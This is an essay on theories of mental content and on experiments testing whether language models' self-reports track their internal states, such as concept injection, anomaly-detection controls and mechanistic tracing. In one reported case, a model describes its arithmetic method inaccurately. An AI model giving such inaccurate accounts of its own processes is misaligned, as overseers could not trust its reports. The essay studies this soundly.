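Cognitive scientists usually speak of unconscious representations without hesitation. The Paris Brain Institute's *Unconscious under conscious influence*, for instance, describes the meaning of an unseen word or number as "unconsciously represented" in the mind or brain. They have good reason to talk this way. When people judge whether 7 is more than 5, an unseen 6 or 9 speeds up their answer, while an unseen 1 or 4 slows it down. The shapes of the digits don't explain this pattern, but 6 and 9 are both more than 5. A psychologist who says that the brain represents them as more than 5 can predict the effect of a digit she has not yet tried. Without mentioning content, she would have to list the effect of each digit separately.

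Seen and unseen digits also influence the same judgement, so it would be odd to explain their effects with two unrelated theories. The visual system's assumption that light comes from above explains mistakes as well as successes. When the lamp is on the floor, we can call the assumption wrong, as we can a belief.

George Graham, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Mendelovici say that nothing in this research conflicts with the view that unconscious states lack content. Both sides agree that these states track things and affect other states, and that treating them as if they had content is useful. David Bourget also argues that low-level systems do not seem to represent anything once we imagine them outside the organism. For example, a slice of visual cortex in a dish would not seem to represent an edge, even if it responded to edges. A cognitive scientist can agree and say that the slice lost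 its content when it lost its function. Similarly, a heart in a dish no longer circulates blood, but that doesn't show that it needed consciousness to do so before.

Martin Davies suggests that Searle may be right about one kind of content and cognitive scientists about another kind, which does not depend on consciousness. If so, a psychologist who says that an unseen 9 makes a person represent nine need not contradict a philosopher who denies that the person's state has the kind of content a conscious thought has. They would disagree only if the psychologist added that consciously thinking of nine involves nothing more than this kind of representation.

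## What the evidence leaves open about the nature of content

Suppose introspection and psychological role both indicate that Nadia is thinking that her cup is blue. We then know which content her thought has, but not what having that content consists in. It might consist in a relation to the cup, a pattern of inferences, a kind of experience or something else.

### Testing a theory and reading one off

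Evidence about which contents people have can still count against a theory of what content is, if the theory predicts the wrong ones. The colour argument against tracking theories works this way, and so does an argument against the view that a content is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The thought that if it is raining then it is raining is true in every possible world, and so is the thought that snow either is or is not white. The view therefore seems to imply that these thoughts have the same content. But Nadia can tell by introspection whether she is thinking about rain or snow.

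The bare claim that contents are sets of worlds does not imply this, just as the claim that mental states are brain states leaves open which brain state is pain. To get a prediction, a theorist has to add which set goes with which content, and she may revise that pairing if the prediction fails. She might also insist that the two thoughts have the same content and differ only in the words that go through Nadia's head. Mendelovici thinks that when a theory of the nature of content conflicts with clear evidence about which contents people have, we should usually trust the evidence over the theory.

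It is much harder to infer the nature of content directly from the evidence, and philosophers' vocabulary can make this look easier than it is. Neil Sinhababu imagines that Katie and Tyler both intensely desire Bumper, a goldfish. Katie is moved to adopt him and Tyler to eat him. Sinhababu infers that the content of each desire is not just Bumper but something about him, such as *I adopt Bumper*. Philosophers call such contents propositional, which may suggest that Katie's desire relates her to an abstract object, a proposition. But her behaviour supports only the claim that she wants something to be the case. She would behave the same way if the content of her desire were a feature of her own mind.

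### Does content come from experience?

Suppose that Nadia sees a picture hanging crooked. Horgan and Tienson (2002) imagine a creature whose whole conscious life is exactly like hers, although it may be a brain in a vat. It too has an experience of a crooked picture, and that experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. Like Nadia, it may also have the experience of fetching a spirit level and discovering that the wall is uneven. Horgan and Tienson conclude that people have a kind of content just because of what their experiences are like.

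Charles Siewert had argued for a similar conclusion in *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he started from the idea that to have a visual experience is for things to look some way to you. For example, it might look to you as if something X-shaped is ahead. If there is, the way things look is accurate, and if not, it is inaccurate. Siewert concluded that the experience itself makes you right or wrong, without anyone having to interpret it.

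Even if nobody could have these experiences without these contents, it wouldn't follow that the contents come from the experiences. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but this alone doesn't tell us whether the sides explain the angles. Gertler (2001) raised this sort of objection to Siewert in *The relationship between phenomenality and intentionality*. She argued that even if certain experiences guarantee certain contents, he had not ruled out the possibility that having those contents gives rise to the experiences.

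In *Phenomenality and intentionality* (2004), Siewert replies that Gertler misunderstood him. He says he meant only that experience has content in its own right and that this fact does not explain what the experience is like, not that experience is more basic than content. He argues separately against some theories that try to explain experience by content. But if his main argument shows only that experiences have content in their own right, it does not support the stronger claim that all content comes from experience.

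Davide Bordini's *Is There Introspective Evidence for Phenomenal Intentionality?* (2016) extends the objection to anyone who bases the phenomenal intentionality theory on introspection. When someone looks at a red car and tries to attend to her experience of red, all she seems to find is the redness of the car. Horgan and Tienson make the same observation about a red pen and take it to support their view. Gilbert Harman and Michael Tye had already used it to support representationalism, on which an experience is the way it is because of what it represents. Bordini thinks the observation suggests at least that what an experience is like cannot vary without its content varying too. Both sides can accept that, and he argues that the observation gives no further support to the phenomenal intentionality theory.

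Bordini reconstructs one way in which Horgan, Tienson and George Graham might get further:

1. Introspection reveals the conditions under which an experience is accurate.
2. What introspection reveals is what the experience is like.
3. An experience is accurate or inaccurate because it has such conditions.
4. So it is accurate or inaccurate because of what it is like.

Representationalists can reject the second step. Tye holds that people are directly aware only of what their experiences represent, and become aware only indirectly of what those experiences are like. Even if the second step is granted, "what the experience is like" might refer to whatever feature gives the experience both its feel and its content. Representationalists can identify this feature with visually representing the car as red, rather than just believing that it is red.

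She can also agree that a creature with exactly Nadia's experiences would represent a crooked picture. On her view, the creature must represent such things to have those experiences, because representing them is what gives it the experiences. Bordini adds that none of this refutes the phenomenal intentionality theory. He argues only that introspection does not support it, and leaves open whether introspection favours representationalism.

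A case of content without consciousness, or the reverse, would be more informative. If the state that an unseen 9 produces has the same kind of content as a conscious thought of nine, that kind of content does not require consciousness. But the two sides dispute whether it does have that kind of content. David Papineau thinks that the same experience could also have had a different content, just as marks on paper could have had the same shapes and meant something else. Mendelovici replies that by "representation" he means having truth conditions, whereas she means what a cartoonist would draw in a person's thought bubble. Someone could accept that truth conditions depend on the person's surroundings and still think that the experience alone determines what belongs in the bubble.

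Mendelovici herself thinks that content and the character of experience are the same thing. She supports this with the example of Nadia, who notices whiteness when she looks at a white page. If content and character were different, it would be arbitrary to say whether that whiteness is the content of Nadia's experience or what the experience is like, unless she were somehow aware of two whitenesses at once. Woodward thinks people sometimes are aware of two, because his white office walls look both uniform and varied.

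Stratman objects that if Mendelovici is right that content and experience are the same thing, it is arbitrary to explain content by experience instead of experience by content. Mendelovici answers that her theory and representationalism differ in their further assumptions. She thinks this one thing is more like what philosophers took consciousness to be than what they took content to be. The difference is real, since many representationalists hope to explain this thing by tracking and she does not. But people cannot notice by introspection that their experiences resist such an explanation.

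### Does thinking relate us to something?

"Nadia is thinking about her sister" has the same form as "Nadia is sitting beside her sister", and Nadia may feel that her sister herself is somehow part of the thought. This suggests that content is a relation between a thinker and something else.

In Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, a character who believes that thoughts are relational says that introspection supports this view. Another replies that a thought about Santa Claus seems just as relational, although Santa Claus doesn't exist. Since thoughts would seem relational whether or not they were, this appearance is poor evidence. Psychological role doesn't help either, since a child who thinks that Santa Claus is coming may leave out a biscuit for him, as she would for an uncle.

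Uriah Kriegel uses such cases to argue against relations. He points out that the following claims cannot all be true:

1. People can represent things that do not exist, such as Bigfoot.
2. Nobody can stand in a relation to something that does not exist.
3. To represent something is to stand in a relation to it.

Kriegel rejects the third claim. Bourget thinks that content is a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition or a group of properties, that exists whether or not Bigfoot does. This view easily explains how two people can believe the same thing, since both can be related to one proposition. It also explains why thoughts are true or false. When Nadia sees a blue cup, her experience presents her with a way the world might be, and the world either is that way or isn't.

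Mendelovici finds it mysterious how a relation to something outside space and time could bring that thing before Nadia's mind or affect what she does. Bourget answers with a traditional view of properties, on which a cup is blue because it stands in a relation to an abstract property, blueness. If a relation to something abstract can make a difference to a cup, perhaps another such relation can make a difference to a mind. This answer will not satisfy those who reject the traditional view. The fact that content affects behaviour therefore bears on the nature of content here, but only given a disputed premise about what abstract things can do.

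Mendelovici's alternative is that contents are aspects of our own mental states. Someone who has a broad smile is just smiling broadly, not standing in a relation to a separate object, the smile. Similarly, representing blue is being in a state with a certain feature, and that feature is the content. On this view, nothing outside the mind has to exist for a person to think about Bigfoot. Two people also cannot literally share a content, but each can have one of the same type, as they might have the same smile.

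Critics ask how such views distinguish seeing a blue triangle beside a red square from seeing a blue square beside a red triangle. If each experience just represents in a blue way, a red way, a triangular way and a square way, the two would be the same. Mendelovici replies that an experience has structure, so that blue goes with one shape and red with the other, and that every theory has to explain how the parts of a content fit together. She gives up her earlier assumption that a structured content is nothing more than its parts combined in some way in *Reply to Philip Woodward's Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2019), and now treats the whole as basic too. She therefore doesn't have to explain how the parts produce the whole, but some readers will feel that this needed explaining.

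Both views can sound absurd when applied to desire. If Nadia wants a beer, and the content of her desire is abstract or mental, it can seem to follow that she wants an abstract or mental beer. Mendelovici answers by distinguishing a content's superficial character from its deep nature. Nadia wants to have an ordinary beer, and this is the superficial character of the content. Its deep nature might still be mental. Similarly, the word "beer" consists of letters, but people who use it to ask for a beer don't want letters.

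Bourget does not accept the distinction. He argues that a content is what a mental state represents, so we cannot "shave off" what is represented from what the content is. Anyone who thinks that part of a content's nature is not represented needs to explain which part. Mendelovici admits that she isn't fully satisfied with the distinction either, but thinks that people can sensibly discuss which contents they have without deciding whether these are abstract. Her own disagreement with Bourget supports this, since they could agree that Nadia wants to have a beer and still disagree about whether this desire relates Nadia to a proposition.

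### Could content be psychological role?

Red spots are evidence that a child has measles, but measles is the infection that causes them. Similarly, Nadia's fetching an umbrella is evidence that she believes it will rain, but her belief need not consist in anything she does. Arguing that content is psychological role because role reveals content is a mistake like identifying measles with its spots.

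A functional role theorist can reply that some properties are just dispositions. Fragility, for example, is the disposition to break easily. If a glass shatters after a light knock, that is evidence that it was fragile before anyone knocked it. Likewise, the theorist can identify the content of Nadia's belief with a large pattern of inferences and actions, most of which never take place, rather than just with fetching an umbrella. We need some further reason to decide whether content is more like measles or fragility.

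A theorist who identifies content with psychological role might argue that this explains why role is such good evidence of content, but we would also expect role to be good evidence if content explained it, as an infection explains spots. It seems natural to say that Nadia fetches the umbrella because she believes that it is going to rain. If her belief had that content only because it led her to do such things, this explanation might seem circular, like saying that a pill made her sleepy because it has the power to make people sleepy. The theorist can answer that the explanation connects this action with many others, such as bringing in the washing, and that the internal state carrying the content causes them all.

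Mendelovici's more basic objection is that she cannot see why playing a certain role should make an internal state represent anything at all. This is hard to see, but people who knew water only from seeing and drinking it could not have seen how it could be hydrogen and oxygen. If introspection does not reveal the deep nature of content, the fact that content does not seem like a role is weak evidence that it isn't one. Those who think content is a role still have to show that roles determine which content each state has. Purely internal roles seem not to, because thoughts about a cup could be reinterpreted as thoughts about a saucer.

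### Does introspection reveal the nature of experience?

Some philosophers think that experience differs from water, which can look the same whatever it is made of. How a pain feels seems to be what the pain is, so perhaps someone who attends to her pain learns its real nature. Philosophers call this thesis revelation.

According to revelation, introspection shows everything that belongs to the nature of an experience. If that is true, and content is a kind of experience, introspection could reveal what content is and refute some rival theories. Nadia finds no functional role when she introspects on her experience of blue. Ordinarily, this might only mean that introspection misses something. But if revelation is true, introspection misses nothing in the nature of her experience, so the experience is not a functional role. Revelation alone would not tell us that content is a kind of experience,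 however, so a functional role theorist could give up her account of experience and keep her account of content.

Mendelovici rejects revelation, the view that introspection reveals the nature of content. Someone who sees an after-image can tell that it looks reddish and round, but not whether her experience is a brain state, a functional state or something more basic than either. Mendelovici allows that introspection may present a whole content, such as a combination of an object and a property, without letting the person pick out its parts. Similarly, someone can taste a whole soup without being able to list its ingredients.

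Her own theory gives her a reason to reject the claim that introspection reveals the nature of contents. She thinks that the blue Nadia experiences is an aspect of Nadia's mental state, but to Nadia it seems to be out there on the cup. A character in the dialogue complains that, however hard he looks, he finds only a blue triangle and never a mental aspect that is somehow bluish and triangular. The reply is that he does find the mental aspect but does not recognise it as one. If introspection revealed the nature of contents, he should recognise it.

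Disagreement among philosophers is also evidence against revelation. Harman looks at a tree and reports finding only features of the tree, while Woodward looks at a wall and reports finding a quality of his experience. A defender of revelation can say that one of them is misdescribing what introspection shows him, but we would then need a way to tell which one, and further introspection is unlikely to help.

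According to Kriegel, in *The Epistemology of Intentionality*, Mark Textor interprets Brentano as holding that intentionality is a primitive notion, and that people learn its nature only by grasping it directly. Kriegel thinks this fits some of what Brentano wrote but is hard to reconcile with Brentano's repeated attempts to analyse intentionality. Even if the view Textor attributes to Brentano is right, someone who has attended to her own thoughts and still wonders whether thinking is a relation will need an argument to settle the question.

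### Does Mendelovici's theory fit the evidence better?

Mendelovici does not rely on revelation. She argues for her theory in the same way that she argues against tracking theories, by comparing its predictions with the evidence:

1. If the content of an experience is what the experience is like, then someone who experiences a simple blue represents a simple blue.
2. Introspection and psychological role indicate that this is what she represents.
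3. So the theory gets such cases right, and tracking theories get them wrong.

This is a legitimate form of argument, but the test is easier for Mendelovici's theory than for its rivals. A tracking theorist finds out what Nadia's experience tracks by measuring how the cup reflects light, and the result could disagree with what Nadia says she represents. To find out what Mendelovici's theory predicts, we have to know what Nadia's experience is like, which we learn mainly by asking her to introspect. We then ask her to introspect again to find out what she represents. We should expect her two answers to match, whatever the nature of content is.

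Psychological role makes the test less one-sided. If Nadia says that violet looks more like red than like yellow, but sorts violet samples with yellow ones and keeps confusing the two colors, one possible explanation is that she represents something other than what she seems to experience. Because her sorting could have conflicted with her report, agreement between them is some evidence for the theory.

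However, many of Mendelovici's rivals make the same prediction. A representationalist who thinks colour experiences represent simple colours will expect Nadia to say and do the same things, as will Bourget, who thinks experience is itself a relation to such properties. So the match counts against theories on which Nadia represents a reflectance that seems nothing like blue, but it doesn't show whether content comes from experience or whether it is a relation.

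The phenomenal intentionality theory matches the evidence most easily in conscious cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument does not make a complete case for the theory, which also has to deal with thoughts, standing beliefs and unconscious states. Mendelovici handles many of these by denying that they have genuine content. She may be right, but then these cases do not confirm her predictions as colour does. Her main reason for preferring her theory is that consciousness seems to be the right sort of thing to produce content, while tracking and functional roles do not. That judgement about what could explain content goes beyond the evidence about which contents people have.

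### Does the definition decide the matter?

Mendelovici defines intentionality by pointing to what people notice in themselves, so the examples that fix the word's meaning are all conscious states. Stratman objects that this definition "seems to guarantee" Mendelovici's conclusion that intentionality is a kind of consciousness.

Defining content by pointing to examples in conscious thought does not guarantee that content is a form of consciousness. Someone can explain "gold" by pointing to a ring, but it doesn't follow that gold is a kind of jewellery. Similarly, the feature that people notice in their conscious thoughts could turn out to be a tracking relation that many unconscious states share. Neander's defence of a tracking theory also started from conscious examples.

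Stratman's charge has more force for states that resemble the examples in some ways but not others, such as Nadia's standing belief that school finishes at three. Mendelovici "somewhat" agrees with Woodward that whether to call the derived content of such beliefs intentionality is a choice of words, but she thinks this content differs from what people notice in themselves. Exactly what someone represents in this derived way may not be settled, and representing it may make no interesting difference to their psychology. These are reasons to distinguish the two, but someone who began with beliefs and desires that explain behaviour could reasonably use "intentionality" for both.

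Stratman argues from zombies, which are imaginary creatures that function as people do but have no conscious experiences. Suppose a zombie version of Nadia looks at the sky and fetches an umbrella. If intentionality is a kind of consciousness, she has no states with genuine content, including beliefs about rain. Stratman doubts that creatures without such states could answer questions, tell stories or read books, and takes this as a reason to think that intentionality is not consciousness.

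Mendelovici could say that the zombie's states track the weather and guide her actions, and that this is enough to get her to the umbrella stand. Stratman objects that this reply depends on defining intentionality in a way that separates it from the explanation of behaviour. But the definition only leaves open whether intentionality explains behaviour. Pointing to Nadia's conscious thoughts also doesn't settle whether a zombie could share the feature pointed to, so a functional role theorist can accept the definition and say that the zombie does share it. Watching the zombie won't decide between Mendelovici and the functional role theorist, because both expect her to fetch the umbrella. Mendelovici needs a separate argument that roles and tracking cannot produce this feature without consciousness.

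## Whether AI self-reports depend on internal states

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. If someone asks it what it is thinking about, it will usually give a fluent answer in the first person. When Nadia says she is thinking about her cup, her answer is evidence of what she represents because something in her connects what she is thinking to what she says. A language model may lack such a connection, in which case its self-reports are not evidence of what it represents, or of whether it represents anything.

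Researchers can investigate this more directly in a language model than in a person. They can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, and change them to see whether its answers change.

### Why fluent answers prove little

Language models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts and feelings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model can learn from such writing how an introspective person talks, whether or not it can introspect. Developers then train the model further in how to answer questions, including questions about itself. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, may only be repeating what it learned in training.

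Models' self-descriptions also vary greatly with the developer and the question. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models what writing prompt they would choose purely for enjoyment, and later asked what their thinking had been like during the exercise. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family denied having preferences or experiences in 82–95% of conversations at both points. GPT-5.1 did so in 5% of conversations at first and 85% later. Most of the other models rarely did so at either point. DeTure argues that developers have trained some models to give these denials. The survey can't establish this, because it compared finished models rather than the same model before and after training. But answers that change so much with the question are unlikely to be a simple readout of a stable internal state.

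Researchers have compared a model's account of how it did a sum with the method they found inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum's rough size, while another works out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the number of about the right size that ends in 5. Asked how it got the answer, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school but not the one the researchers had found.

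Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance. Nothing in its training required the two abilities to agree. The model was much like the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, who explained their choices with the reasons an outsider would have guessed. Its mistake was about how it added, and people are also poor at reporting their own mental processes. So the case does not show that a model cannot report which numbers it is adding.

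Sometimes the model's account does match its internal computation. When the same model was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and the researchers found that it had internally worked out the square root of 64, as those steps implied. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. They may have missed something, because their method captures only a fraction of what happens in the network. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the style of the two answers which one to believe.

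### Four criteria

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that it would have been different if the state had been.
3. Internality: this influence does not pass through text that the model has already written.
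4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state of its own, and does not simply turn the state into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer only because of its training meets the accuracy criterion but not the grounding one. A model that notices it has mentioned the sea in every sentence and concludes that it must be preoccupied with the sea fails the internality criterion, because anyone reading the conversation could conclude the same.

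To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model might begin with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer, and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be true and would depend on the model's internal state, but the model might not have registered anything about that state before saying the word.

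This criterion is demanding even for people. On Byrne's account of introspection, someone who concludes that it will rain can report that she believes it without first inspecting the belief. The criterion also matters less if we only want evidence of what a state represents. If a model reliably outputs "love" when it is in a state that represents love, that output is evidence of the state's content, even if the model is not aware of the state.

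### Adding a concept and asking about it

To test these criteria, Lindsey used a method called concept injection, which works as follows:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer of the network just before it answers. (A network processes text in a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before.)
2. Subtract the average of the activations that other words produce at the same point. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that is associated with bread in particular.
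3. In a new conversation, explain to the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On some trials, add the vector to the activations at the same layer while the model reads the question and answers it. On the others, add nothing.

If *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the vector and α for the strength of the injection, the change is simply

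*h* → *h* + α*v*

The text of the conversation is the same with or without the injection, so the model cannot tell from the text whether one occurred. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, identified the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

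A success is therefore good evidence that there was an injection. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with 100 clean trials, a success would increase the odds of an injection more than sixfold. A failure is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, since about 80% of injections also ended in failure.

In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" and then remarked that the ocean remained calm, so the injection had affected what it wrote even though it didn't report one. In another trial, it reported the injected "amphitheaters" only after the word had appeared in its answer, so the report does not meet the internality criterion. When the injection was too strong, the model often wrote nonsense.

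Injections do not seem to make the model more likely to say "yes" to everything, because when Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no", it did not say "yes" any more often. Lindsey also tested whether an injection might make the model more likely to talk about bread, with claiming to detect a thought about bread being the easiest way to do so. In this version, the model could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. When the prompt did not mention injections and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Success seems to depend a good deal on telling the model what to look for.

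Another experiment resembles the one in which people defended a choice of photograph they had not made. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model used information about its earlier activations, and did not just judge whether the word fitted the conversation. The result also shows that altering those activations can give the model a false belief about what it intended.

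The successful trials meet the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality. Lindsey says his evidence for metacognitive representation is only indirect. An impulse to say "bread" would not by itself lead a model to answer that it detects an injected thought, so the model must have registered at least that something was unusual.

These results are a poor guide to how often current models would succeed. The newest models Lindsey tested were Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic has released several generations since. Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the older Claude models, but the more capable of those older models did not consistently outperform the less capable ones. Later studies of how injection works have mostly used smaller models with publicly available weights.

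### Is the model only noticing that something is odd?

In Lindsey's experiment, whenever someone had altered the model's activations, the model was also in an unusual state, so we cannot tell from its answers whether it was detecting the alteration or the unusual state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two with what they call a gaslight condition. They left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

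When Singh and colleagues let models report only an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B behaved much as Claude had. They detected some injections and rarely reported one on ordinary trials, but they also reported injected thoughts on the gaslight trials. The researchers then added the option of saying that someone had manipulated the text. With this option added, Llama performed near chance and chose the injected thought too often, Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened, and a third model, Gemma-3-27B, also failed. The researchers conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular, not specifically to interventions on their activations.

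This is good evidence that these models do not know when someone has tampered with their activations, but weaker evidence that their reports don't depend on their internal states. The gaslight prompt also changes the activations, as any text does, and might well put the model in an unusual state. A woman who feels dizzy may not know whether the cause is the wine or the merry-go-round she has just got off, but she can still be right that she is dizzy. The models were similarly wrong about a cause, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

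Their deeper objection is that no score on such a task could establish introspection in the sense that interests them, which they think requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. Injection guarantees this, because the input is the same either way. Second-order computation means that the model produces its report from representations of its other representations.

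Everything a language model does depends on its activations, so a self-report can depend on them without being introspective. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could detect injections very reliably without representing them as anything. They compare what is missing to a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values themselves.

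They mean introspection as Armstrong described it, in which one part of a mind scans another. They acknowledge that a model could more easily meet the standards of philosophers such as Carruthers and Byrne, whose accounts don't require an inner scanner. Evidence of content doesn't require an inner scanner either. A petrol gauge has no representation of its own workings, but if it depends on the level in the tank, we can use it to find out how much petrol there is. To use a model's reports as evidence of what it represents, we need to know whether they depend on the right states and whether anything else could produce the same reports.

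### Finding the parts that produce the report

If a model used the simple rule that Singh and colleagues imagine, we could see this by looking inside it, so several groups have tried to find out how models detect injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B. They found that some features of the network, which they call gates, normally make the model answer "no" when someone asks about injected thoughts. Shortly after the injection layer, other features respond to unusual changes, with different features responding to different kinds of change. These features suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "yes".

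The model does not have this ability from the start. Before Gemma had learned to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested a similar model, OLMo, after each stage of its training. It began to tell the two kinds of trial apart only after learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Training it just to imitate good answers did not have this effect. The pairs could be about almost any subject, so the model did not learn this from being taught how to describe itself.

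Training may also make models less likely to report what they detect. When injections were fairly weak, the ordinary version of Gemma reported only 10.8% of them and never gave a false alarm. After the researchers removed the pattern of activations that leads it to refuse requests, it reported 63.8% and gave false alarms on 7.3% of trials without an injection. The increase could be mainly due to a stronger tendency to say "yes". The altered model's *d′*, a measure of sensitivity used in studies of human awareness, is about 1.8. The ordinary model's can't be calculated, because the formula needs a false alarm rate above zero, but if the true rate was one in a thousand, its *d′* was about 1.9. The two versions may have been equally good at telling the trials apart, with the ordinary one using a much stricter criterion. If so, a model's "no" is poor evidence that there was nothing to detect,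 as it is when people say they noticed nothing.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a more exact task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave a model ten labelled words and injected a vector at one of them or at none. The model had to name the label or answer "none", and they scored only the first piece of text in its answer so that it could not use anything it had already written. Three models named the right label on 54%, 44% and 66% of injection trials, where guessing among the ten would give 10%. These figures are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models did well with them. The models were also less reliable without an injection. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of those trials.

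They traced these answers to attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in the middle layers, which they also call gates, affect whether the model reports a change at all. In a later layer, one or two "router" heads help select the position it names. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at another, the model usually named the word from the router heads' trial. When they returned the gate heads to normal, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still had information about the position.

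Zou and colleagues don't accept anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection, because they count a model as having introspective access if it detects a change inside itself and its report meets Lindsey's criteria. Their results also rule out the simplest version of the rule that Singh and colleagues describe. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors did not lead the models to name the right word, so the models were not responding to size alone. A critic can still say that the gate heads are a more selective anomaly detector, and that nothing in the network represents the change as a change in the network's own states. Knowing which heads produce the report does not show what, if anything, those heads represent.

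Locating an injection is less impressive if the injection is easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences while OLMo 3 32B read them, then asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's main phase of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of that phase, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe did far better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights.

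So an injection leaves an obvious mark throughout the network, and a model that learns to detect this mark may be unable to detect much else about itself. Rubin and colleagues also found that the model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected the vector a few layers later, so a poor score may show only that the experimenters chose the wrong layer.

The question "Which sentence was altered?" implies that one was, so the model only has to locate the alteration, not decide whether there is one. This may explain why OLMo was so good at locating injections before it had the later training that, according to Macar and colleagues, it needs to detect them. If different parts of the network handle locating and detecting, as Zou and colleagues found in other models, training could easily produce one ability before the other.

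### Could an observer do as well?

Outside these injection experiments, a model's internal states depend on the text it is reading, which an observer can also read. The model might therefore describe its states correctly by inferring from the text what they are likely to be, as an observer could.

In one kind of experiment, models that seemed to read their own activations directly may instead have noticed differences in the text they were shown. Li Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations as it read short descriptions of what someone had done, such as telling her baby that she loved her. They divided the descriptions into two groups according to where the activations fell along some direction. They then showed the model examples from each group and asked it to classify new ones, which it did better than chance. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did just as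 well using only the network's initial encoding of the words, before any further processing.

They also replaced the direction with an arbitrary one unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions. The model's accuracy then dropped almost to what it would get by always giving the more common answer. This shows that the model cannot report every fact about its activations, but people cannot report every fact about their brains either. Nadia can say that she is thinking about a cup without knowing which of her neurons are firing. An arbitrary direction may be a feature of the vehicle that carries no content, so the model's failure to report it is not much evidence that it cannot report content.

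A study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of how models handle conflicting information has the same problem. They gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer. One model, Llama 3-70B, predicted which of three categories described how strongly it had favoured the true answer, and was right 46% of the time. A classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on only the names of the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

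To show that a model has privileged access, we have to compare it with an observer that has the same outside information. Good comparisons of this kind are rare. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that in most studies the observer either has seen only the model's input or is the same altered model answering as if about someone else.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made a particularly careful comparison. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure which of two sentences it favours without asking it. Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, so that only one was grammatical. They measured a model's preference directly as

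Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated a second score, Meta, from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its Meta score should predict its own Direct score better than it predicts another model's.

Even without introspection, however, a model's answers should predict its own preferences better than those of a very different model, because a model resembles itself most closely. So Song and colleagues included nearly identical models, such as two trained the same way from different random starting points. Among 21 models, answers predicted the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they found no extra advantage when a model predicted its own. The same was true when they asked which word would best continue a text.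 The models were good at both tasks, but asking a model and comparing its probabilities often gave different answers for the same pair of sentences. It seems that a model answers questions about grammar using what it has learned about grammar, not the probabilities with which it would write the sentences.

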